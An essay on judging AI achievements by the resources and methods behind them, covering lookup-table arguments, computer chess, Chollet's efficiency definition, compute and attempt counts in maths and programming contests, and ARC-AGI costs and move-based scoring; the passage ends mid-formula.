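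Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, uses this to defend the Turing test. He accepts that Block is right in principle, but argues that no table could exist that would pass a test of any reasonable length. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries five bits of information, which comes to about 16.7 bits a second. Every bit doubles the number of possible conversations. After ten seconds there are about 10^50 of them, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth, and each further second multiplies the total by about 100,000. If the table needs at least one bit of storage for each conversation, a store of S bits can cover a conversation of at most t seconds, where

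$$t=\frac{\log_2 S}{16.7}$$

The table below applies this formula to stores of different sizes. The smallest, about 10^9 bits, comes from Turing. He predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a computer with this much storage would leave an average judge with no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. The two largest assume that every Planck volume, a unit far smaller than an atomic nucleus, stores one bit. Shieber calls this assumption a gross overestimate.

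| Store | Capacity in bits | Longest conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's predicted computer | 10^9 | 1.8 seconds |
| Sphere one mile in radius, a terabit per cubic centimetre | 2 × 10^28 | 5.6 seconds |
| Sphere the size of the Earth, one bit per Planck volume | 4 × 10^126 | 25 seconds |
| Sphere the size of the universe, one bit per Planck volume | 5 × 10^183 | 37 seconds |

Turing's prediction can't have been about a lookup table, because the table would have run out of answers within two seconds. The time limit for a universe-sized table is also too generous, since signals would take billions of years to cross it. If every part of the table has to be within a light-second of the machine, the limit falls to about 26 seconds.

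The estimate barely depends on its inputs. Making the universe ten times older, and so ten times wider, adds only 0.6 seconds. (Shieber's conversion also overstates the number of Planck lengths in a metre by a factor of about 2.6, and correcting that shortens the universe-sized conversation by a quarter of a second.)

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has used complexity theory, the study of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, to argue that a machine that holds a long conversation with feasible resources must be doing something better than looking up stored replies. A table of stored replies grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, while a program that works out its replies can grow far more slowly.

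Block anticipated the proposal that an intelligent system must avoid exponential growth. People might fail a rule that bans such growth altogether, because human thinking may only postpone it for long enough to be useful. But if postponing it is enough, a cleverly shortened lookup table might qualify too. Block suggests that such a table could aim to do only as well as an ordinary person, who would get bored during a long test, misread sentences and ramble. He also points out that a rule about growth concerns what goes on inside the machine, so anyone who adopts it has accepted that method matters.

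The last point seems right, but the shortened table is less convincing. By Shieber's formula, a table for five minutes of conversation would have to cover about 10^1500 conversations, so it would have to be shortened to a tiny fraction of its full size. After that much shortening, the machine would be less like a table and more like a program that composes its replies.

Shieber's argument about size rules out only a machine that stores all its answers in advance. A chess program cannot store a move for every possible position, so one that plays well must work out its moves, but it could do this by brute-force search, as Deep Blue did. The argument limits how much a machine can store, whereas brute-force search mostly uses time and processors.

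The argument also depends on the judge being free to ask anything. A table of answers to a published 400-question test needs only 400 rows, so a good score on that test may come from memory, even if the same score on unseen questions could not.

### Counting moves and seeing what matters

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus distinguished counting out, in which a player goes through moves and replies one by one, from zeroing in, in which the player sees at once that one part of the board matters. A strong player might notice that a rook is undefended and only then start counting out ways to attack it. Dreyfus argued that the chess programs of the time could only count out, and he expected that approach to stall because the number of possibilities grows quickly.

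Dreyfus's distinction between counting out moves and zeroing in on promising ones was a poor guide to how well computers could play chess. A program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus himself in 1967, and Deep Blue beat the world champion thirty years later by counting out moves. The distinction was much better as a description of how people and early programs differed. Kasparov considered so few positions that he must have been ignoring nearly everything Deep Blue examined. AlphaZero makes the distinction less sharp because its network rates moves before the program searches them, which looks quite like zeroing in.

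John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, also disliked brute force in chess, but for a scientific reason. The mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced very fast flies but only a little science.

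McCarthy named three features of human play that the tournament programs of 1997 largely replaced with computing power. First, people discard most moves without examining them. Early programs did too, but they sometimes discarded good moves, and from about 1969 programmers got better results by having the machine examine every move. Second, people reject a move when they have seen a similar one fail, while the 1997 programs rejected the same moves millions of times. Third, people divide the board into regions, study each somewhat separately, and then consider how they interact. McCarthy asked readers to imagine chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play this almost as well as ordinary chess, but that the 1997 programs would be unable to search deeply.

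In 1997, McCarthy wanted tournaments to admit only programs with "severe limits on computation", for example one second a move on a single design of machine. An earlier draft, *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (McCarthy, 1989), suggested giving programs difficult positions and seeing which found the answer after examining the fewest positions. The two rules would reward different things. AlphaZero, which examines few positions but does a lot of arithmetic on each, would do very well under the 1989 rule, but its result under the 1997 rule might depend on which machine the organisers chose.

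McCarthy was right that much of the search was unnecessary. In 1989 he predicted that search efficiency would improve by factors of thousands and even millions, and AlphaZero's improvement was roughly in the thousands. But it did not come from the kind of research he recommended. He said that dividing the board into parts was absolutely necessary for Go, and that nobody knew how to make computers do it effectively. AlphaGo beat leading professionals without anyone programming it to do this. Its networks may have learned to do something equivalent, but if so, they learned it through a very large amount of computation.

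In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton argues that as computation gets cheaper, general methods that make use of it eventually beat methods built on researchers' own knowledge. The general methods he means are search and learning, and his evidence comes from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. According to Sutton, many computer chess researchers were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and objected that brute-force search was not how people played.

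In the essay, Sutton says which research methods win in the long run. People sometimes cite it as if it showed that only results matter, but someone can accept his claim while denying that the winning systems are intelligent. He doesn't say that using more computation makes a system more intelligent, or that a result is worth as much at a million dollars as at one. He ends by saying that he wants systems that can make discoveries as people do, instead of systems that contain what people have already discovered. Block's table is an almost pure example of the second kind.

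### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced the ARC puzzles, François Chollet proposes an alternative to measuring intelligence by skill. He argues that a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in the answers or supplying unlimited practice. High skill alone is therefore little evidence of the system's intelligence, since the intelligence may have been the developer's. Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much practice it had.

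His full definition uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In a much simplified form it is

$$\text{intelligence}\approx\text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill reached}\times\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{built-in knowledge}+\text{practice}}$$

Generalising is difficult when a system faces situations very different from those it practised on. Block's table scores close to zero because its built-in knowledge is enormous and it never faces anything its programmers did not prepare for.

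For example, suppose a person and a machine reach the same skill at a new game, the person after 50 games and the machine after five million. If both began with built-in knowledge worth 1,000 games of practice, the person's score is about 4,800 times the machine's. If instead the person inherited knowledge worth five million games and the machine started with none, the two scores are almost equal. Nobody knows how to measure what people inherit in units of practice, so the comparison could give almost any result. Chollet proposes comparing systems that start with similar built-in knowledge, and choosing tasks that require only the basic knowledge all people share, such as what an object is.

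Chollet's main definition measures efficiency only in terms of knowledge and practice, though he mentions that one could also measure it in computation, time or energy. A machine that learned a new game from three examples and then spent a million dollars of computation on each move could score very well. The definition therefore supports complaints about systems that needed vast amounts of practice, but does not by itself support complaints about systems that are expensive to run.

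### Human limits as a standard

A common reply to all these arguments is that people use brute force too, but don't notice it. Natural selection acted on an enormous number of variations over hundreds of millions of years, and every human baby inherits the results. The brain also has billions of neurons working at the same time. A chess master who sees at a glance that a rook matters may be relying on a great deal of parallel processing. Dreyfus's distinction between counting and seeing might then partly reflect which processes players are aware of.

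The reply that evolution was itself a massive search works against anyone who says that such a search disqualifies a system in principle. It doesn't show that people and machines are equally efficient. Evolution's search resembles the one-time computation used to build a model, because everyone who has ever lived benefits from it in everything they do. A program that runs a large search for each new chess position has to repeat that computation every time. Evolution also selected for animals that could survive and reproduce, not for skill at chess.

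The human brain's computing resources are also partly accidental. Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, points out that the width of the birth canal, the need to move around and limited energy all restricted the brain's size, and that it did not evolve to do algebraic number theory. If human limits come from facts like these, it is hard to see why they should apply to intelligence in general.

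Efficiency comes in degrees, so any cut-off needs a reason. Pruss (2024) suggests repairing the Turing test by limiting the machine's memory to within a factor of ten of a person's, which would exclude machines like Block's, as intended. But a far looser limit would exclude them just as well, since even Shieber's store with a radius of one mile does not get beyond six seconds of conversation. Pruss's limit might also exclude a machine that reasoned well but remembered a great many facts. McCarthy's limit of one second a move was an equally arbitrary number, but its purpose was to make programmers look for better ideas.

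For some tasks, limiting the method would serve no purpose. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Some mathematicians found the proof unsatisfying because it gave them little insight into why the theorem is true. But if each step is valid, the theorem is true, no matter how long the machine took or how many dead ends it explored. Likewise, a software repair that works is valid however the machine found it. A milestone for proving a theorem should therefore accept the proof, though a different test is needed to show whether machines can explain it to students.

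### What the method says about the next task

Method matters most when people use a result to predict how a program will behave in other situations. Block describes a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If someone typed a sentence containing "father", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. But the program rarely fooled people who set out to test it for long, and a programmer who had read its two hundred lines of code could have predicted how it would fail.

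A person's score on one test is usually evidence of their other abilities. In his debate with Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker noted that vocabulary, memory for digits and factual knowledge tend to go together in humans, which is why a general measure of human intelligence exists. He added that a few lines of code can recall strings of digits far better than any person, but that this does not help cure diseases. An employer can reasonably guess that an applicant with an excellent memory has other strengths, but the same guess about a machine may be badly wrong unless its method would also work on other tasks.

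Testing can replace some of this guesswork. Shieber's 2007 paper considers a judge who draws questions at random from a large pool. Suppose a machine can handle fewer than half of the questions in the pool. The chance that it will nevertheless get more than three quarters of a random sample of k questions right is less than

$$e^{-k/16}$$

With 100 questions this is about one in 500, and with 1,000 it is about one in 10^27. A long enough random test can therefore establish a general ability without anyone examining how the machine works. But the conclusion applies only to the pool from which the judge drew the questions. Testing a program on a thousand ordinary chess positions would tell you almost nothing about how it would play on McCarthy's wide board. You could find that out by studying how the program works or by having it play on the wide board.

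## Time limits, practice and number of attempts

Contests for people usually fix how long everyone has, what tools they may use and how many answers they may submit. They set no limit on computation, because each person has one brain and the time limit already restricts what it can do. A time limit restricts a machine much less, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once. In four and a half hours, a thousand copies can do 4,500 hours of work, which would take a single copy about six months without a break.

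### Mathematics against the clock

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants have 4.5 hours to solve three problems on each of two days, according to VnExpress' *Chinese teen with cerebral palsy stuns world with back-to-back Math Olympiad golds*. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal. According to HotNews.ro's *Două modele AI au obținut 100% la cel mai prestigios concurs de matematică* (2026), this took them two to three days. Students have an average of an hour and a half per problem, so three days on one problem is 48 times as long. People had also translated the problems into a formal language beforehand. AlphaProof practised during the contest by writing variations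 of the problems and training on its own proofs of them. Students may also try easier versions of a problem, but only before the session ends. The result showed that a machine could solve hard Olympiad problems, but a student who took three days would not have won a medal.

A year later, OpenAI and DeepMind each reported 35 points, exactly the gold threshold, and both kept to the human time limit. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that OpenAI's unreleased model had two sessions of four and a half hours, with no internet, tools or code, and that three former IMO medallists graded its proofs for the company. The programmer Simon Willison noted that this time nobody had to translate the problems for DeepMind's model. The IMO's own coordinators graded DeepMind's proofs, and Dawn (2025) quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score.

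Neither company said how much computation it had used. The Decoder reported criticism of OpenAI for this, and DeepMind said only that its model explored several solutions in parallel. The organisers had no rules requiring them to disclose this. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says that no formal agreements governed AI participation in 2025, and describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark scripts on the spot.

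This makes the size of the advance hard to explain. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly published competitions, found that the models it could test scored below 40% on the same problems, compared with 83% for the unreleased models that scored 35 points. The best model it tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better with several tries. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* reports that, taking the best of four attempts, it solved one problem and earned significant partial credit on two easier ones. The unreleased models may have been much better at mathematics, or they may have made far more attempts, and a score of 35 points is consistent with either explanation.

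In July 2026, two Chinese companies claimed the first perfect scores by AI at the maths Olympiad. In *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, Chen (2026) reported 42 points for dots-note-3.0, the lightest of three related models from the social media company RedNote. Huawei claimed the same score for its system Celia. Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. After the students had finished, companies received the problems and had to submit answers within a set time. RedNote said that the rules banned human help and that the organisers graded the answers.

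The news reports rely on the companies' own announcements for these claims. RedNote's model is light, which suggests that each attempt took fairly little compute, but a light model can make a great many attempts. The evidence for other perfect scores that month is weaker. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) reports that an investor ran four more models on the problems himself and had AI agents grade the proofs.

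The number of attempts can matter as much as the time limit. A student hands in one script, but Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), a test by a company that makes a coding assistant, ran every model several times and kept its best score on each problem. Suppose a model has an even chance of fully solving each of the six problems. It can expect 21 points with one attempt at each, and 39 with four attempts if only the best counts, which is more than enough for gold in 2025. Cline disclosed that it kept the best scores and that its prices cover only the best run. Four runs at 12 cents each would still cost only 48 cents.

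### Programming contests

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) penalizes rejected submissions. Teams of three share one computer for five hours, and each rejected submission adds 20 minutes to the time recorded for a problem if the team eventually solves it. OpenAI said its system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 World Finals within five hours. The best human team solved 11, and DeepMind's Gemini solved ten. OpenAI's system needed only one submission for each of 11 problems, but nine for the last. Under the contest's rules, eight rejections add 160 minutes to the time used to break ties, but the problem still counts as solved.

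The ICPC rules count only submissions as attempts, not drafts. DeepMind said that several Gemini agents each proposed solutions, ran code and tests, and improved their programs using all the agents' attempts. The three students on a team can also work this way, but they have to take turns at the keyboard.

Some contest organisers have started to write rules for AI systems. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) invited companies to enter AI systems as a pilot project, which it planned to formalise after its 2025 contest. A separate olympiad in artificial intelligence gives each model six hours for three problems and scores every solution in the same computing environment (IOAI, 2026). But each organisation runs its own model, so two entries that meet the same deadline may have used very different amounts of hardware.

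### Open problems on a fixed budget

For unsolved problems, there is no exam whose conditions an AI test could copy. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of such problems, and AI companies announced solutions to several during 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao about such evidence: "Successes are announced and failures are not." The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, wrote that OpenAI had tried its model on "a bunch" of open problems and solved ten. Solving ten out of twenty would be astonishing, whereas solving ten out of two thousand would still be useful to mathematicians but would suggest a much lower chance of solving the next problem.

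Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. They built a test that fixes the list of problems and the budget in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, looking for the most difficult and interesting ones. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and an automatic checker verifies the proof. The model works alone and without internet access, but has mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. It gets one attempt per problem and must stop after $300 of computation or 72 hours of work.

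Adamczewski and Bloom ran five models. Four solved nothing, and an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247. Astra also solved a third problem by disproving a conjecture for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because it was over budget. Astra could exceed the budget because OpenAI had not yet published its prices, so the software calculated its spending at an older model's rates, about half the real ones, which allowed it to spend up to $572 per problem. Epoch then made many more attempts with larger budgets and different settings, and Astra's total rose to five.

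| What counts | Computation | Problems solved, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt each, up to $300 | about $20,000 | 2 |
| The same attempts, up to about $570 | about $37,000 | 3 |
| All of Epoch's attempts with Astra | over $220,000 | 5 |
| Solutions by anyone, up to 29 October 2026 | unknown | 17 |

The second row's total is an estimate based on the spending on each attempt. The last row comes from the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and includes solutions found with or without AI. Many of them came at once in October, when OpenAI released more than 700 proofs.

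The average cost per solved problem was about $10,000 in the capped run and $44,000 across all attempts, though no successful run cost more than $1,384. Most of the money went on failed attempts, including 172 at 56 problems that Astra never solved. Quoting only the cost of the successful run would leave out the failures, as Cline's 12-cent figure did, but the omitted amount would be much larger.

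The score of two looks stable, because Astra solved one of those problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, always for less than $300. It solved two of the other three problems only once in three attempts each, so the total of five could have changed with different luck.

The test also requires work that mathematicians usually skip. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the 18-page proof could cite. A model might find a proof and still score nothing because it lacked the resources to write it out in Lean.

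There is no human baseline for these problems, and it would be hard to make one. Bloom picked only problems that people had failed to solve, so the human score was zero on the day he finished the list. Of the 1,217 problems on his site, 652 were still open, so people would have scored far better on a random selection. If Epoch hired mathematicians and gave them 72 hours per problem, they would almost certainly solve none, but that would be a poor test of people who spend years on a question and abandon most of the ones they try. Nobody has recorded how much time mathematicians have already spent on the problems, though the conjecture that Astra disproved for $405 dates from 1931.

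So a score of 3% can't be called above or below human level. Because Bloom chose only problems whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, the score supports the claim that Astra can sometimes produce work of publishable importance on its own, for a few hundred dollars when it succeeds. It doesn't show how often a mathematician would have solved the same problems.

### Whose practice counts

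An exam's time limit does not cover the practice a competitor did beforehand. AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that began with only the rules of Go, played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A professional who played five games every day for 50 years would play about 91,000, less than a fiftieth as many. AlphaGo Zero learned in less time than any person could, but it needed far more games to do so.

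DeepMind's 2015 program DQN trained on about 38 days' worth of play for each Atari video game. The professional tester who supplied the human scores had practised each game for about two hours, so DQN had more than 400 times as much practice.

A professional Go player doesn't start from the rules alone, as AlphaGo Zero did. Teachers and books pass on openings that earlier players worked out over centuries, and people playing a million games a week would pass AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million in five weeks. If all of humanity's games count as the professional's practice, AlphaGo Zero looks like a much more efficient learner. Counting them all seems too generous to the machine, because almost none of those games influenced anything a student reads. But counting none of them ignores the lessons the professional gets from games other people played. A fairer experiment would give a person and a program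 the same instruction, or use a game that neither has seen before.

Evolution also gave people a head start, but nobody can convert it into a number of games, just as nobody can with Chollet's definition of intelligence. The head start is relevant to why people learn from so few examples, but it hardly matters when choosing between a person and a machine today, since neither choice requires running evolution again.

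Schooling is different because every new Go professional needs a childhood of training, whereas a trained AlphaGo Zero can be copied. The millions of games a program plays against itself therefore matter little to someone who wants ten thousand Go players. Needing that much practice may rule out a machine for tasks where practice is slow or dangerous, such as surgery, since a robot can't practise on millions of patients. Some forecasters' definitions limit practice directly, and some tests instead count the moves a system makes while learning a new game.

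### Progress as better trade-offs

If two systems get the same score with different amounts of time, practice and computation, a single record for "best performance" leaves out most of what a user would want to know. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, suggested speaking of "states of the art" in the plural, so that the best result on an ordinary computer and the best on the world's largest cluster are separate records. The first may be more relevant to some purposes even though the second is higher. He also argued that, other things being equal, a result shows more progress if the system needed less human help to reach it.

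Brundage later developed this idea more fully with Martínez-Plumed and colleagues. They complained that researchers report performance carefully but usually neglect the resources used to achieve it. The eight resources they list are data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, computation, network facilities, human labour and time. These can often replace one another. A developer with few labelled examples might, for instance, pay people to label more or write some expert knowledge into the program.

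Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use the Pareto front to compare systems without deciding what each resource is worth. This is the set of systems that no rival beats on one measure without doing worse on another. Imagine that system A solves 80% of a set of problems for $10, B solves 90% for $100, and C solves 75% for $50. C is off the front because A solves more for less. A and B are both on it, and the choice between them depends on how much the extra 10 points are worth to the user. A new system that solved 80% for $1 would be progress, even though B is more accurate. A system that solved 91% for $1 million would set an accuracy record, but the researchers would count it as progress only if somebody valued results in that range.

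The researchers compared the AlphaGo family on playing strength, computation and human input, which they measured by the strength of the players each program had learned from. The earliest version was not on the Pareto front because AlphaGo Zero played better with less computation and no human games. Only AlphaGo Zero and the version that beat Lee Sedol were on it. AlphaZero was missing, even though the researchers considered it a breakthrough, because its advantage was that it could also learn chess and shogi, and their chart did not measure generality.

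The second case was a collection of Atari games that researchers use to test learning programs. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues compared about twenty systems on these games. Many of the original papers did not state their computation clearly, so the team estimated it roughly from the method and from later comparisons. The front included variants of a recent system called Reactor, a method that could train in an hour, and Best Linear, a simple program from the early days of the benchmark. An ordinary leaderboard would put Best Linear near the bottom. The team also found that researchers had at first pursued higher scores with some disregard for computation, but had recently become more concerned with efficiency.

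The shape of the front depends on how users can combine systems. With Atari, a user can train one system for half the games and another for the rest, using about half the resources each would need for all the games. A Go player who wants an opponent of intermediate strength could switch at random between a strong program and a weak one, but building both would take the full resources for each. A straight line between two points on the chart is therefore realistic for Atari but misleading for Go.

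The same chart can include people. AlphaGo Zero is stronger than any professional, but a professional reaches a very high standard after far fewer games, so both belong on the front when one axis is practice. The scores and time limit of the 2025 Olympiad systems are known, but the systems cannot be placed on the computation axis without a figure for how much computation they used.

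## Efficiency as part of the score in the ARC-AGI tests

The companies that entered the Mathematical Olympiad did not have to say how much computation they used. ARC Prize, by contrast, has required a cost with every score since it tested o3 in December 2024, and its *Leaderboard* plots the two against each other. In 2026 the organisation made efficiency part of the score itself, measured in game moves instead of money. The two measures can give very different results. The best system of September 2026 needed about half as many moves as a typical successful player but cost many times as much.

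### Half a test by enumeration

In an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the kind o3 attempted, the worked examples are pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the left grid of every pair into the right one. For example, each left grid might contain several scattered shapes, and each right grid only the largest shape, recoloured red. The sample puzzle in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) has three example pairs. François Chollet wrote 1,000 of these puzzles by hand. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report that also covers the earlier tests, the grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, the cells come in ten colours, and people take about 30 seconds a puzzle on average.

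Trying every possible rule is much easier than trying every possible answer, which is hopeless because there are 10^100 ways to colour even a 10-by-10 grid. A programmer writes a library of basic operations, such as mirroring the grid, cropping it to the largest shape or swapping two colours, and the computer runs every sequence of them. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 two-step programs, a million with three steps and 100 million with four. The computer uses the example pairs as a verifier, running each program on the left-hand grids and discarding it unless it reproduces every right-hand grid exactly. Few wrong programs survive, because a single wrong cell is enough to reject one.

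A machine can therefore solve any puzzle whose rule is a short combination of operations in the library, without judging which rules are plausible. The winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams solved about 20% of the private test puzzles this way. ARC Prize gives a higher figure for enumeration, up to 50%, which probably includes every puzzle that at least one of several such programs could solve, since different libraries suit different puzzles. Longer rules are impractical to find because each extra step multiplies the number of programs by 100, so a seven-step rule would require searching 100 trillion programs.

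So a score of 50% on ARC-AGI-1 was weak evidence of anything except fast hardware and a good library, for which the person who wrote it deserves some of the credit. Scores well above 50% were harder to explain that way.

### What o3 gained from 172 times the computation

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a version of o3, now known as o3-preview, on 100 puzzles from its semi-private set, which it keeps unpublished but shows to models through their developers' servers. The model scored 87.5% with 1,024 samples per puzzle, at a cost of about $4,560 a puzzle. A smaller run with six samples per puzzle scored 75.7% and cost about $27 a puzzle.

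The larger run used 172 times as much computation, which is about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added

$$\frac{87.5-75.7}{\log_2 172}=\frac{11.8}{7.4}\approx 1.6\ \text{percentage points}$$

The larger run cost $456,000 in total and the smaller one $2,680, a difference of about $38,000 for each of the dozen or so extra puzzles solved. The gain looks rather small when measured in points per doubling, because a system at 75.7% has little room to improve. But the extra computation almost halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. If another 172-fold increase halved it again, the score would reach about 94% at $784,000 a puzzle, but two runs are too few to show whether the pattern would continue. ARC Prize also tested o3-preview on 400 public puzzles. Even the larger run failed about 9% of them, and ARC Prize described those puzzles as straightforward for people.

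Chollet, who wrote ARC Prize's post about the result, denied that o3-preview had simply applied brute force to the test. One reason he gave was that giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced the same scores. OpenAI's models grew enormously from 2020 to 2024, while their scores on the test rose from 0% to 5%. He thinks of each of those earlier models as a store of millions of small programs, which responds to a prompt by fetching whichever program fits. A new puzzle needs a program that is not in the store. He believed that o3 could assemble one, in words, by combining pieces it already had.

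The cheaper run is the best evidence for Chollet's view. It used only six tries, far too few to count as enumeration, and still scored far above what enumeration had reached. But he also attributed the high cost to a search through "an enormous number of paths", including many that the model abandoned. The search was therefore very large, though much better guided than enumeration, and calling it brute force in the loose sense of using vast computation does not contradict him.

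The training data complicates this, because OpenAI had trained o3-preview on most of the public training puzzles and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the o3 OpenAI sold from April 2025 scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium, and that OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on ARC puzzles. This version was also smaller and used less computation, so there is no way to tell how much of the drop came from the change in training.

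### A price nobody ever paid

Estimates of the cost of the larger o3 run rose from about $3,400 a puzzle to about $30,000, then fell to $4,560, although nobody repeated the run. All three multiply the same number of tokens by a guessed price, because OpenAI never sold o3-preview.

The first figure dates from the announcement, and Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* gives it as the original estimate. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, an expensive OpenAI model already on sale, which produced the $30,000 estimate. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop argued that o1-pro was a closer match for the amount of computation o3 had used at test time, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (2025). In December 2025, ARC Prize changed to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. The run had used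 about 57 million tokens a puzzle, which comes to about $4,560 at that price.

These revisions show that price can be a weak measure of computation. It depends on what the seller decides to charge, and here ARC Prize had to guess even that. But the three estimates range from 680 to 6,000 times a person's $5 fee, so o3-preview missed the human-cost standard under all of them.

ARC Prize also limits spending. Its main chart shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and after the March revision Sherwood News noticed that o3's winning score was missing. Contest entries on Kaggle are limited to $50 of computation for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. In 2025 the contest used ARC-AGI-2, a harder set whose puzzles take people about 300 seconds instead of 30. The winning team, from Nvidia, scored 24% with a small model that trained on artificial puzzles before the test and trained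 further during it.

### From $4,560 to 52 cents

The cost of solving the original puzzles fell quickly. In December 2025, ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 a puzzle. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at 52 cents a puzzle.

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
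| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

The cost of beating o3-preview's score fell by a factor of nearly 9,000 in 14 months. At the average rates of decline that Genewein and colleagues give, even a fall from $4,560 to the $5 that a person was paid would have taken about three to five years.

However, that $5 is a generous benchmark. If a puzzle takes 30 seconds, $5 works out to $600 an hour. Someone on $20 an hour would earn about 17 cents in that time, a third of what Gemini 3.1 Pro cost. The model therefore cost a tenth as much as a person paid the test fee, but three times as much as a person paid an ordinary wage.

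It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better reasoning. ARC Prize believes that developers' models have had a lot of practice on this type of puzzle, whether or not anybody intended it. A developer can have a model invent millions of new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. ARC Prize's evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, another Google model. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with a prompt that did not mention ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, it still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers.

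This shows that the model had been exposed to ARC data, though not how much that helped. If practice on that data accounts for much of the fall in price, then developers replaced search during the test with training before it, as in Jones's Hex programs, and the 52 cents excludes the cost of that training. The exclusion need not concern someone who just wants puzzles solved, but it matters to anyone who reads the lower price as a sign that machines have become better at handling new problems, which is what Chollet designed the test to measure.

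### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. A player can sometimes win the first level by accident, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

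The score depends on how many moves a system makes on its first encounter with a game. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that efficiency could also refer to data, time, computation or risk, and calls using moves to stand for all of them an "opinionated decision". One advantage of this choice is that people and machines both make moves, so the unit applies to both, unlike tokens or brain activity. A system that makes few moves also has to learn from little experience, as Chollet's theory of intelligence requires, while a system that blindly tries everything will use many moves.

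ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports on a summer 2025 contest that scored entries on three hidden games. Most entries explored more or less at random, with some rules or learning to avoid useless moves. The winner, StochasticGoose, made nearly 350 clicks in one game before it learned what was clickable.

| Entry | Levels completed | Moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
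| Blind Squirrel | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

Fluxonian, which used a language model, completed fewer than half as many levels as Blind Squirrel but still scored higher. ARC Prize admitted that some of the trial games had been too easy to beat by random search. For the full test, it ran random players for up to a million moves to check that they could not get past the introductory levels. It aimed for a random player to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

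### How the score works

Suppose a human baseline of h moves for a level, and a system that completes it in a moves. The system's score for that level is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

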